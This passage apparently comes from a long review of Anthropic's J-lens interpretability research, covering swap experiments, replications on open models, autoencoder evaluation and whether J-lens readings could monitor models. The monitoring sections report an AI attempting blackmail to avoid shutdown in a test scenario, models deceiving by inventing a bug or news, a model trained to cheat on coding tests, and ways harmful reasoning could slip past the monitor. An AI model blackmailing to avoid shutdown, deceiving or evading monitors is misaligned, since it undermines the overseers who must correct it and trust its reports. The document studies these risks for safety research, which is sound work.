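Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The last row is the most surprising because the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. A model relying on the swapped representation should have treated that sentence as matching the rest of the passage and answered "no".

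The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space and strongly affect the model's answers in some tasks without affecting its answers in others. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact.

The result is harder to interpret because the researchers swapped the vectors only at the tokens of the question, so the tokens of the passage still carried their original content. A model continuing a Spanish text can attend directly to the Spanish words before it, and each Spanish word it writes adds another cue. The model could also have used the passage to name the language, yet its answer followed the swap, so the tasks do differ. But they may differ in where the model gets the information as well as in how it represents it. Swapping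 the vectors at every position would separate these explanations. The sample is also small, and even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate as low as 63%.

### Swapping the length of a line

The other experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. A model has to track the line length to continue such a passage. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue the text, state the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that number written as a word. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, this time at every position.

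In one passage, the model gave the line's length as 46 characters. After the swap it gave 65, which is in the predicted range, though an exact exchange would have produced 66. The first letter of the number's name changed from F to S, as it should for any number in the sixties. When the model continued the text, it broke the line in the same place with or without the swap. The other passages showed the same pattern.

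The number was not always in the J-space, unlike the name of the language. Number tokens were absent from the J-lens readings when the model continued the text. They appeared at twenty positions when the model had to state the length. They appeared at more positions when it had to give the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that task.

This absence means that the swap adds little evidence about line breaks. A coordinate swap does almost nothing when neither concept is present, so the line breaks would stay the same whatever the model was using to track their length. The better evidence is that the model broke lines correctly while the J-lens showed no number, so the model must have been tracking the length in some other form. The J-lens can detect these numbers, because it showed them when the question changed.

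The two experiments therefore have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they agree. In the language experiment, the researchers had something to swap but swapped it at only some positions. They swapped at every position in the line-length experiment, but there was little to swap when the model was continuing the text.

A third comparison in the same paper shows the same pattern with grammatical properties. When asked to predict the next word of a passage that needed an adjective, the model chose one, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The results for the past tense were similar. The model evidently used the grammatical property in both tasks, but a name for it entered the J-space only when the model had to state it.

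### Is there a rule for which tasks need the J-space?

Anthropic's researchers propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever later process the context requires, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. Naming an author in the language of a passage is an unusual request that combines two pieces of information. A language model constantly continues text in the same language during training, so it could have dedicated circuits for that task.

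The rule is plausible, but it is hard to test without an independent way to tell which tasks are automatic. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the rule would be true of every task and predict nothing. They acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear, and that for an arbitrary task they have "no way of predicting in advance" whether the model will use the J-space.

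Some of their own results also don't fit the rule well. Spotting a foreign sentence counts as automatic, but the model does it in response to an explicit question, and a person would probably have to pay attention to do it. The losses on trivia questions in the fourteen-task battery don't fit well either.

The J-space might instead matter whenever an answer depends on the identity of a concept, however practised the task is. This rule would explain the language results equally well. To name the language, or an author who wrote in it, the model has to identify the language. To spot a foreign sentence, it only needs to detect that two stretches of text differ, and to continue the passage, it can imitate the words already there. An experimenter could test the rule by asking, for example, whether a passage is in the main language of Mexico. This is a yes-or-no question, like the one about the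 foreign sentence, but the answer depends on which language the passage is in. If swapping Spanish for French changed the answer to "no", the form of the answer couldn't explain why detection was unaffected.

Testing the original rule would require a measure of automaticity that doesn't involve the J-space, such as how often a task occurs in the training text. This would have to be measured separately for each model, because models differ in what they were trained on. A result from Claude may therefore not hold for another model, even if the rule is correct.

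### Two replications on the same open model

Two groups have repeated parts of Anthropic's work using the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They averaged the Jacobians over 25 text sequences of 128 tokens, while Anthropic used 1,000 sequences. They measured how highly the lens ranked each intermediate, and how much swapping the intermediate raised the probability of the new correct answer. For comparison, they also read and swapped both the answer and the Chinese word for the intermediate. They read the English intermediate with the logit lens as well.

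| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Questions in several languages | Replicated for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Naming a chosen item after a swap | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence | Moderate success |
| Similarity of J-lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks of layers, but less distinct |
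| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts word associations as a success because the test accepted only one correct word, and related words ranked much higher than others when the team looked at individual examples. He made that judgement after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the multilingual result. The failures are hard to interpret because they may reflect experimental error, a weaker model or, on factual recall, questions that were too easy. The team had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer.

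*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* uses the same model as its non-looped baseline, with a lens averaged over 1,000 sequences. Its swap results were close to Anthropic's. Swapping the intermediate produced the predicted answer on 47 of 90 two-step questions. In the reuse test, which applies the same swap to questions about a country's capital, language and so on, 80 of 192 swaps succeeded, compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.5. When the model had chosen an item from a category, swapping that item for another brought the new one into the top five answers in 69% of trials.

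These results don't contradict Nanda's finding that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate on two-step questions, because a success rate for intermediates alone doesn't show which of the two the model was responding to. But since the model was the same, the higher rates suggest that Nanda's weak effects are partly due to the questions or the scoring.

One result clearly did not carry over from Claude to Qwen. When researchers added a concept to Claude's activations while it processed the user's message, Claude could often report that concept. In Qwen, the highest-ranked of 101 added concepts was only 173rd among the model's possible next tokens.

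The same study repeated part of the language and line-length experiments, but measured only whether the information was readable, not what happened after a swap. In Qwen, the name of a passage's language was among the top five words in the J-lens whenever the question made the language relevant, and never when it didn't. In Claude, the name had been present regardless of the task. Line lengths were almost never readable in Qwen, even when the question asked for them. The models therefore differ in which information appears in the J-space and when. The main finding from Claude, that swapping the same information affects some tasks and not others, still needs to be tested on open models.

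### Smaller models

*small models have a global workspace* extends the two-step test to five models with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Its author fitted a lens to each model on 100 documents and set the thresholds for success in advance. The success rate for swaps includes only questions that the model had answered correctly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* calculates the rate over all 90 questions, including those the model got wrong. The table gives both rates for all eight models.

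| Model | Parameters | Correct without a swap | Successful swaps | Share of all 90 questions | Successes divided by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 27 billion | 57 | 47 | 52% | 82% |
| Huginn (looped) | 3.5 billion | 25 | 5 | 6% | 20% |
| Ouro (looped) | 2.6 billion | 43 | 26 | 29% | 60% |
| Qwen3 Base | 1.7 billion | 37 | 18 | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 28 | 11 | 12% | 39% |
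| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 8 | 3 | 3% | 38% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the denominator, the smallest Qwen3 model looks either almost unaffected by swaps or fairly responsive to them. The last column is better for comparing models, because a model that can't answer a question probably isn't computing the intermediate either. That column's figures for the first three models are upper limits, since some swaps may have succeeded on questions the model had first got wrong. Anthropic's 70% for Sonnet 4.5 needs little adjustment, because Sonnet answered nearly all of its questions correctly.

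A missing intermediate can produce a low score, as one riddle in the looped-transformer study shows. The riddle was which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. In its J-space, "euro" became less common from the second loop to the last, while "Italy" became more common. Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" and related words were almost absent from its J-space at every depth. Because there was no intermediate to swap, a failed swap on this question would not have shown how Huginn uses the intermediates it does compute.

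Training on conversations and instructions doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. The Qwen3 Base model had no such training but had the highest success rate of the five small models. Its lead over the instruction-trained version (49% to 39%) is too small to mean much with so few questions. Anthropic's researchers also found J-space content in a Claude model before this stage of training.

The contrast with GPT-2, where all 22 swaps failed, is less likely to be due to chance. If swaps worked 40% of the time in GPT-2, the probability of 22 failures in a row would be about 1 in 76,000. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for GPT-2's success rate is only about 15%. The intermediate was readable on 13 of the 22 questions, so this is another case in which a readable concept apparently had no effect.

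The reason GPT-2 differs is less clear. The author suggests modern pretraining as the explanation, but that covers data, architecture and vocabulary, all of which changed between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 also got only 8% and 17% of the questions right, and some of those answers may have come from guesses or memorised associations that involved no intermediate. The lens may also work less well on GPT-2, where its main directions held no more of the activation variance than chance would predict. In the Qwen3 models, they held about twice as much.

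The result also depends on the strength of the swap. Doubling it raised the number of successes in the reuse test from 76 to 101 on Claude, but lowered it from 73 to 14 on Ouro and from 25 to 2 on Huginn. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a public collection of lenses for 36 open models, warns that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better across fewer layers. A fair comparison would require trying several strengths and ranges of layers on one set of questions, then testing the best setting for each model on another set.

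Some results of the reuse test recur across models. Swaps between countries were the most successful kind in Claude, Ouro and Huginn. Swaps between number words did poorly in Claude and never worked in Ouro or Huginn, so the difficulty with numbers is less likely to be specific to Claude.

### What the failed test on GPT-2 measured

In another test, on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, but this isn't evidence against the J-space. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to output. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within the top 43.

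Predicting the next token is a poor test of a method for finding intermediates. When a model is about to output "8", a lens that shows "spider" scores badly on this test, even though "spider" is what the researcher wants to find. In Claude, the J-lens was worse than two other lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network, but it was the best of the three at finding intermediates.

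The J-lens also did worse on a second measurement, which looked at tokens up to five positions ahead and is closer to the lens's intended use. This is a reason to doubt the quality of the lens on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text when computing the Jacobians improved the average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, probably because those tokens have unusually large activations. The J-lens still did worse after this change, but the improvement shows how much a few positions can distort the average.

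Neither measurement changed an activation, so both show how well a person can read the next tokens from the activations, not what influences the output. For GPT-2, the relevant evidence on that second question is the 22 failed swaps.

Readings have also been more successful on another small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. *J-Space* applies the J-lens while the model processes a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" is the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, before the logit lens shows it at all. This is a single example with no swap, so it too shows only what can be read from the model.

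### A subspace shared across layers

Researchers using other methods have also found subspaces that carry much of what a model needs for a particular task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied a reverse dictionary task. The prompt pairs descriptions with the words they describe, then gives a new description, and the model has to supply the word. The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got about 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

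To find a subspace, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token for many objects. From about the middle of the network onwards, the main directions of variation stayed similar from layer to layer. The researchers then looked for a projection W_ℓ at each layer ℓ that gives every object nearly the same coordinates G at all of these layers, by minimising

Σ ‖G − X_ℓ W_ℓ‖²

where each row of X_ℓ is the activation for one object. They used a permutation test to decide how many dimensions to keep, retaining those on which the layers agreed more than shuffled data would. The method therefore looks for what persists across layers. It doesn't use the model's output, and it doesn't try to find the smallest subspace that works.

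To test the subspace, they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, ran the model, and replaced only the part of the activation inside the subspace with its value from the uncorrupted run. At around layer 40 of 80, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. When they corrupted the words in the examples instead, it recovered 88%. Restoring random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Restoring the original subspace in later layers worked less well, probably because the model had already started to use the corrupted examples.

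Recovering 91% of a drop in log-probability recovers less than 91% of the drop in probability. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 80% in the intact run and 1% in the corrupted one. The log-probabilities are −0.22 and −4.61, a difference of 4.38. Recovering 91% of that difference brings the log-probability to about −0.62. This corresponds to a probability of 54%, which recovers about 67% of the drop in probability.

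The model may use the geometry of the subspace, or that geometry may be only a by-product. The distances between objects in the subspace stay much the same across layers and sets of examples. But similar objects might lie close together because they have similar descriptions, without any later layer using those distances. Restoration can't show which is true, because it puts back the particular object's position along with everything else in the subspace. It would work even if the arrangement of the other objects were irrelevant.

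Xu and colleagues use a transfer test to check whether the relation between two objects keeps its meaning in a new context. They take the difference between the objects' positions under one set of examples, rotate it to fit another set, and add it to the activation there. They learn the rotation from other objects, so it isn't fitted to the two in the test. If the model then favours the second object, the relation has kept its meaning. They also ablate the subspace and, separately, delete everything outside it. They conclude from these interventions that the subspace is central to the model's predictions and not a by-product.

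Even a successful transfer supports only a limited version of that conclusion. It indicates that a given difference in position has a consistent effect on the output, but the effect would also be consistent if each object had its own fixed direction and later layers read those directions one at a time. To show that the model reasons with the distances themselves, an experimenter would have to change the distances between objects while keeping each object recognisable, and then predict which mistakes the model would make.

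### Putting the results side by side

The table lists the main interventions on small sets of directions, including the ablation of a subspace for dates that Fadnavis and colleagues found with distributed alignment search.

| Model | Directions changed | Variance share, where known | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-space part of a probe (25 vectors) | 10–15% of the probe | Swap | 61% of 90 answers changed as predicted |
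| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Remainder of the same probe | 85–90% of the probe | Swap | 28% of 90 answers changed as predicted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 J-lens vectors at each position | At most 10% of the activation for about 25 vectors | Heavy ablation | Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10 J-lens vectors at each position | 4.3% of the activation for 50 vectors | Ablation | 64% of correct answers survived (control: 97%) |
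| Huginn | 10 J-lens vectors at each position | 10.2% of the activation for 50 vectors | Ablation | 4% of correct answers survived (control: 93%) |
| Ouro | 10 J-lens vectors at each position | 21.5% of the activation for 50 vectors | Ablation in the last three loops | No correct answers survived (control: 88%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Subspace shared by middle and late layers | – | Restoration | 88–91% of the lost log-probability recovered |
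| Gemma 2 2B | 4 dimensions | – | Ablation | Accuracy on date questions fell from 42% to 0% |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. The variance shares for the probes describe a difference between averages, while the others describe whole activations. Among the others, the figure for Claude is how much more variance J-lens vectors explain than random directions do, whereas the figures for Qwen, Huginn and Ouro include the variance that random directions would have explained. The effects are also measured in different ways, as new answers produced, correct answers lost or log-probability regained.

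The questions appear to differ too. Qwen kept 64% of its answers after an ablation similar to the one that reduced Claude's two-step accuracy to near zero. But the numbers of correct answers for the two looped models match those in the reuse test, which suggests that the Qwen ablation used that test's questions, such as the capital of France. These questions name the concept and need only one step, so the result is weak evidence that Qwen depends less on its J-space than Claude does.

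The two rows for Claude's probes can be compared directly, since they come from the same prompts and the same intervention. The rows for Qwen, Huginn and Ouro come from one study that used the same method throughout, but the layers differed between models, as did the questions each model could answer. In those three models, the damage increased with the variance share. Qwen had the smallest share and lost the fewest answers, while Ouro had the largest and lost all of them. This could be a coincidence, since there are only three models and they also differ in size, architecture and training. But it is a reason not to assume that a small share of the variance has as large an influence on answers in every model as it does in Claude.

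## What the results allow an interpreter to conclude

In the Claude results, a small share of the variance in the model's internal activity had most of the effect on its answers. A tool can therefore describe nearly all of a model's activity and still leave out the part that determines its answers, which matters for how researchers judge their tools. The results have also raised the hope in AI safety that, if a model's reasoning passes through a small set of readable representations, people might be able to oversee the model by reading them.

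### Scoring a tool by reconstruction

Researchers usually train and judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they reconstruct activations. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard training objective, in which h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and z is the list of feature amounts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature amounts, and it pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation.

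In the earlier toy case, x had 96% of the variance and y had 4%, but the output was 0.1x + 3y. Suppose one dictionary reconstructs only x and another only y.

| Dictionary | Activation variance explained | Output variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps x, replaces y with its average | 96% | 97% |
| Keeps y, replaces x with its average | 4% | Less than 3% |

The J-space could be in the same position as y. It has at most 10% of the activation variance, so an autoencoder could miss it completely and still explain about 90%. In the experiment that split probes for intermediates, the remainders had 85% to 90% of the variance but changed fewer than half as many answers as the J-space parts, so a score based on variance would favour the less influential part.

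Massive activations can make the score almost meaningless. If one principal component has a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the unexplained fraction of everything else is larger than the reported fraction by a factor of about

1 / (1 − w₁)

The study's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. The unexplained shares, 0.04% and 33%, differ by a factor of 825, which implies that the first component accounted for about 99.9% of the total variance. Reporting the variance explained without that component would be an easy improvement.

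### Scoring a tool by its effect on outputs

An interpreter can also test a reconstruction by putting it in place of the original activation, letting the model continue, and measuring how much the output changes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this for a physics model that estimates the direction of neutrinos. Inserting the reconstruction changed the estimated direction by an average of 0.65°, while inserting the average activation changed it by 56°. The reconstruction therefore did only about 1% as much damage as removing the information altogether. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of disease histories, reports reconstruction, sparsity and the KL divergence of the outputs separately, so readers can see a poor result on one measure even when the others are good.

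The average effect on outputs can fail to reveal that a dictionary has lost the J-space. Ablating the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 left most predictions on ordinary text unchanged, but accuracy on two-step questions fell sharply. Suppose one position in 200 requires an unstated intermediate. A dictionary that loses every intermediate might cause a KL divergence of 4 at those positions and none elsewhere, for an average of 0.02. A dictionary that slightly distorts every representation might cause a divergence of 0.03 at every position. The first dictionary has the lower average divergence, although it would be useless for studying reasoning. An evaluation therefore needs to include tasks that depend on intermediates and report the results on them separately.

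A large effect from ablating a single feature need not mean that the feature represents the content of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the features that matter most to the model are less likely to reappear when a researcher retrains the autoencoder from a different random start, and traces this pattern to massive activations. The earlier experiments on these activations showed that removing a value that hardly varies can ruin a model's predictions without revealing anything about the text's content.

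A researcher can also build output effects into the training. Let J be a matrix that estimates how changes in an activation affect the final layer. Multiplying every activation by J before training changes the squared error to

‖J(h − ĥ)‖²

Errors with larger estimated effects now receive larger penalties. In the toy case J is the row (0.1, 3), so the penalty is 0.96 for losing x and 36 for losing y, which reverses their order of importance. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) draws on the J-space work and takes a similar approach. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that matter most for passing information to later layers, then reshapes the activations before training the autoencoder. The paper compares the results with ordinary autoencoders and with unprocessed activations on standard benchmarks, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful set of features.

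This should help with low-variance content, but it brings back circular selection, so researchers need to test the features on effects that the training didn't reward. Training for effect also keeps the method's other assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that widening a dictionary keeps splitting its categories into finer ones, whatever the network does. If a larger autoencoder has separate features for poodles and terriers, the model may still use a single representation of dogs.

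A reconstruction objective can still produce a useful tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded only accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested without saying so. Because a written description has limited room, training may favour broad facts about the situation, which help to predict many parts of an activation at once.

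The most useful way to compare tools is often by how well they do the job people want them for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons this way, selecting them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, and no reconstruction score would have predicted this difference between detection and steering.

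### Whether reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model

*Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence currently comes from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

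Reading the J-space might fill the gap, since it can show intermediate results that the model never writes down. But for this to be a sufficient monitor, the particular reasoning that leads to harm would have to pass through the J-space, not just some of the model's reasoning. The lens would also need words for that reasoning, and a reviewer would have to notice those words among a huge number of harmless readings and recognise what they mean.

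Some of the evidence that safety-relevant reasoning passes through the J-space comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

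Anthropic's researchers tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by ablating the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark", at every position in the workspace layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario thirty times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 (7%).

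If ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs aren't fully independent, because they share six prompts, but the increase is still unlikely to be due to chance. In most ablated runs, the model still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

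In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates an effect on silent reasoning, because the ablation may change the model's decisions simply by stopping it from writing words such as "test". He still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the normal runs, even when it didn't mention a test.

A rough calculation supports him on this last point. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180 normal runs. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate of the ablated runs, the probability of seeing no blackmail in those 52 runs would be about 2%. However, those runs may have differed from the others in other ways. A more direct check would block the model from writing the 28 tokens without changing its activations. If blackmail stayed at zero, the difference would have to come from the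 model's internal representations.

### Training a model to reflect

The other main piece of evidence is the experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to reflect on ethical principles. Anthropic's researchers took ten thousand partly finished tasks and added a question to each, such as what the most honest next step would be. The model wrote its answers with access to twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same answers without the principles. They trained it only on these reflections and never asked it to reflect during the tests.

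In one test, the model continued from 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created a fake one, and it had to summarise the progress so far. Ablating the directions for ethics-related words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the untrained model's 0.25. This narrowed the gap between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the benefit of training depended on those directions.

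On the deception scenarios, the models differed by 0.33 before ablation and 0.25 afterwards, so the words on the researchers' list accounted for only about a quarter of the benefit. Someone monitoring only those words would have missed most of what made the trained model behave differently.

This is also a favourable case for the J-lens. The training taught the model to talk about ethics, so it is unsurprising that ethical words appeared in a set of representations defined by what the model is disposed to say. A behaviour that a model learns through practice, without learning to describe it, might leave less trace in that set. Nanda finds the training method interesting but gives it little weight as evidence for the J-space in particular, because he thinks several theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

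### What a monitor could miss

The experiments on line breaks and language switching showed that a model can use information without the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic too. For example, a model might at first have to work out how to cheat on coding tests, but later cheat through a fixed circuit. Nobody has demonstrated this for a serious harmful behaviour in Claude, but the researchers can't rule it out because they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

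The J-lens is also limited to single tokens, so reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, may appear only as an ambiguous word such as "reward". Nanda notes that in a test with an automated auditing agent, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) instead trains probes to detect the internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A probe can detect the behaviour without a word for it, but its developers have to know what they are looking for.

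Even a clear reading can have several meanings, because the J-lens lists words without showing how they are related. In Anthropic's audits, "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognized an artificial scenario as a test, when Opus 4.5 recognized fabricated search results as an attack, and when Opus 4.6 was about to deceive by inserting a made-up bug into a program. A reviewer would need the surrounding text to tell these cases apart.

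J-lens readings may also fail to distinguish a model that cheats from one that was only trained on documents about cheating. Researchers deliberately misaligned a model by training it on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then using reinforcement learning on such tasks, during which it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of this model's response, and almost none at the start of a normal model's. But these words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

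False alarms would be a serious practical problem because serious misbehaviour is presumably rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains it, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would contain serious misbehaviour. A flag would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but the monitor could still be valuable for choosing which conversations to examine by other means.

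Better lenses should reduce some of these problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediates more reliably than the original J-lens. These changes address noise but don't help with behaviour that bypasses the J-space.

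### How much the researchers claim

Anthropic's researchers call the J-lens "a useful addition to the auditing toolkit" but say it is incomplete. They recommend it as a way to flag transcripts for review with few resources. They reject the claim that any sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space.

Nanda also expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour than at confirming them. In his best example, Opus 4.5 ignored search results and reported invented news instead. He says he wouldn't have guessed that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it was reading, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "injection" at those results. He expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if the lens were no help in a particular investigation. If it showed signs that a model was aware of a test it hadn't mentioned,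 he would raise his estimate of such awareness by "a moderate amount".

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic had begun basing production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems right given the published evidence. A suspicious reading is a good reason to investigate, but a harmless one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

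### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

The title of Anthropic's paper refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The researchers claim that the J-space has many of the functions of such a workspace, but not the full architecture. They found no clearly separate processors in the model, and a transformer has no loops within a forward pass. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

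Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, are enthusiastic about the comparison. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, accept the name but ask how much of the theory it implies. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

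- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

They consider the evidence for the first claim strong. They see some evidence for the second but aren't convinced, and they think the third describes something different from what the researchers found.

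One disagreement is about how much the model's workspace can hold. A human workspace is supposed to hold very little, and Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. They were initially troubled by the estimate of 25 active J-lens vectors, but suggested that many of these could be aspects of a single idea. Anthropic later added an experiment with word lists that supported this suggestion, since it found only one or two unrelated words at any one layer. Butlin and colleagues worry that counting J-lens words will instead underestimate capacity, because the model's real workspace may contain concepts that the J-lens can't name. Repeating the list experiment with a lens for whole phrases would help to show whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

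Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space's many connections to the long-range neurons that they believe broadcast information across the brain. Butlin and colleagues object that this wide influence may partly reflect circular selection. The vectors might have little else in common, with some affecting arithmetic and others affecting writing through separate mechanisms. The attention heads that relay J-space content are the best evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might relay only some of the concepts, or relay them imperfectly. It is also unclear what broadcasting would mean in a model without distinct modules to receive the information.

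The commentators agree more about the J-space's causal role. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one accessible concept for another as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also proposed tests based on human studies. Lindsey adapted one in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that, for example, a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. Similarly, people seem to need conscious access to link two events separated by a delay. But the adjacent version is probably also easier, because a model can solve it by learning which word follows which. A matched ablation outside the J-space would show whether the longer version is simply easier to disrupt.

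Butlin and colleagues accept that the arithmetic and two-step experiments show earlier J-space contents influencing later ones, as reasoning requires, but they want to know whether this influence is more general. In a unified stream, everything currently in the J-space would help determine what enters next, whereas in a loose collection, 21 might lead to 42 regardless of what else was there. Anthropic's researchers haven't yet explained how representations enter the J-space. An experiment could keep the arithmetic problem the same, change an unrelated concept in the J-space, and measure whether the next intermediate result still appears at the same layer and strength.
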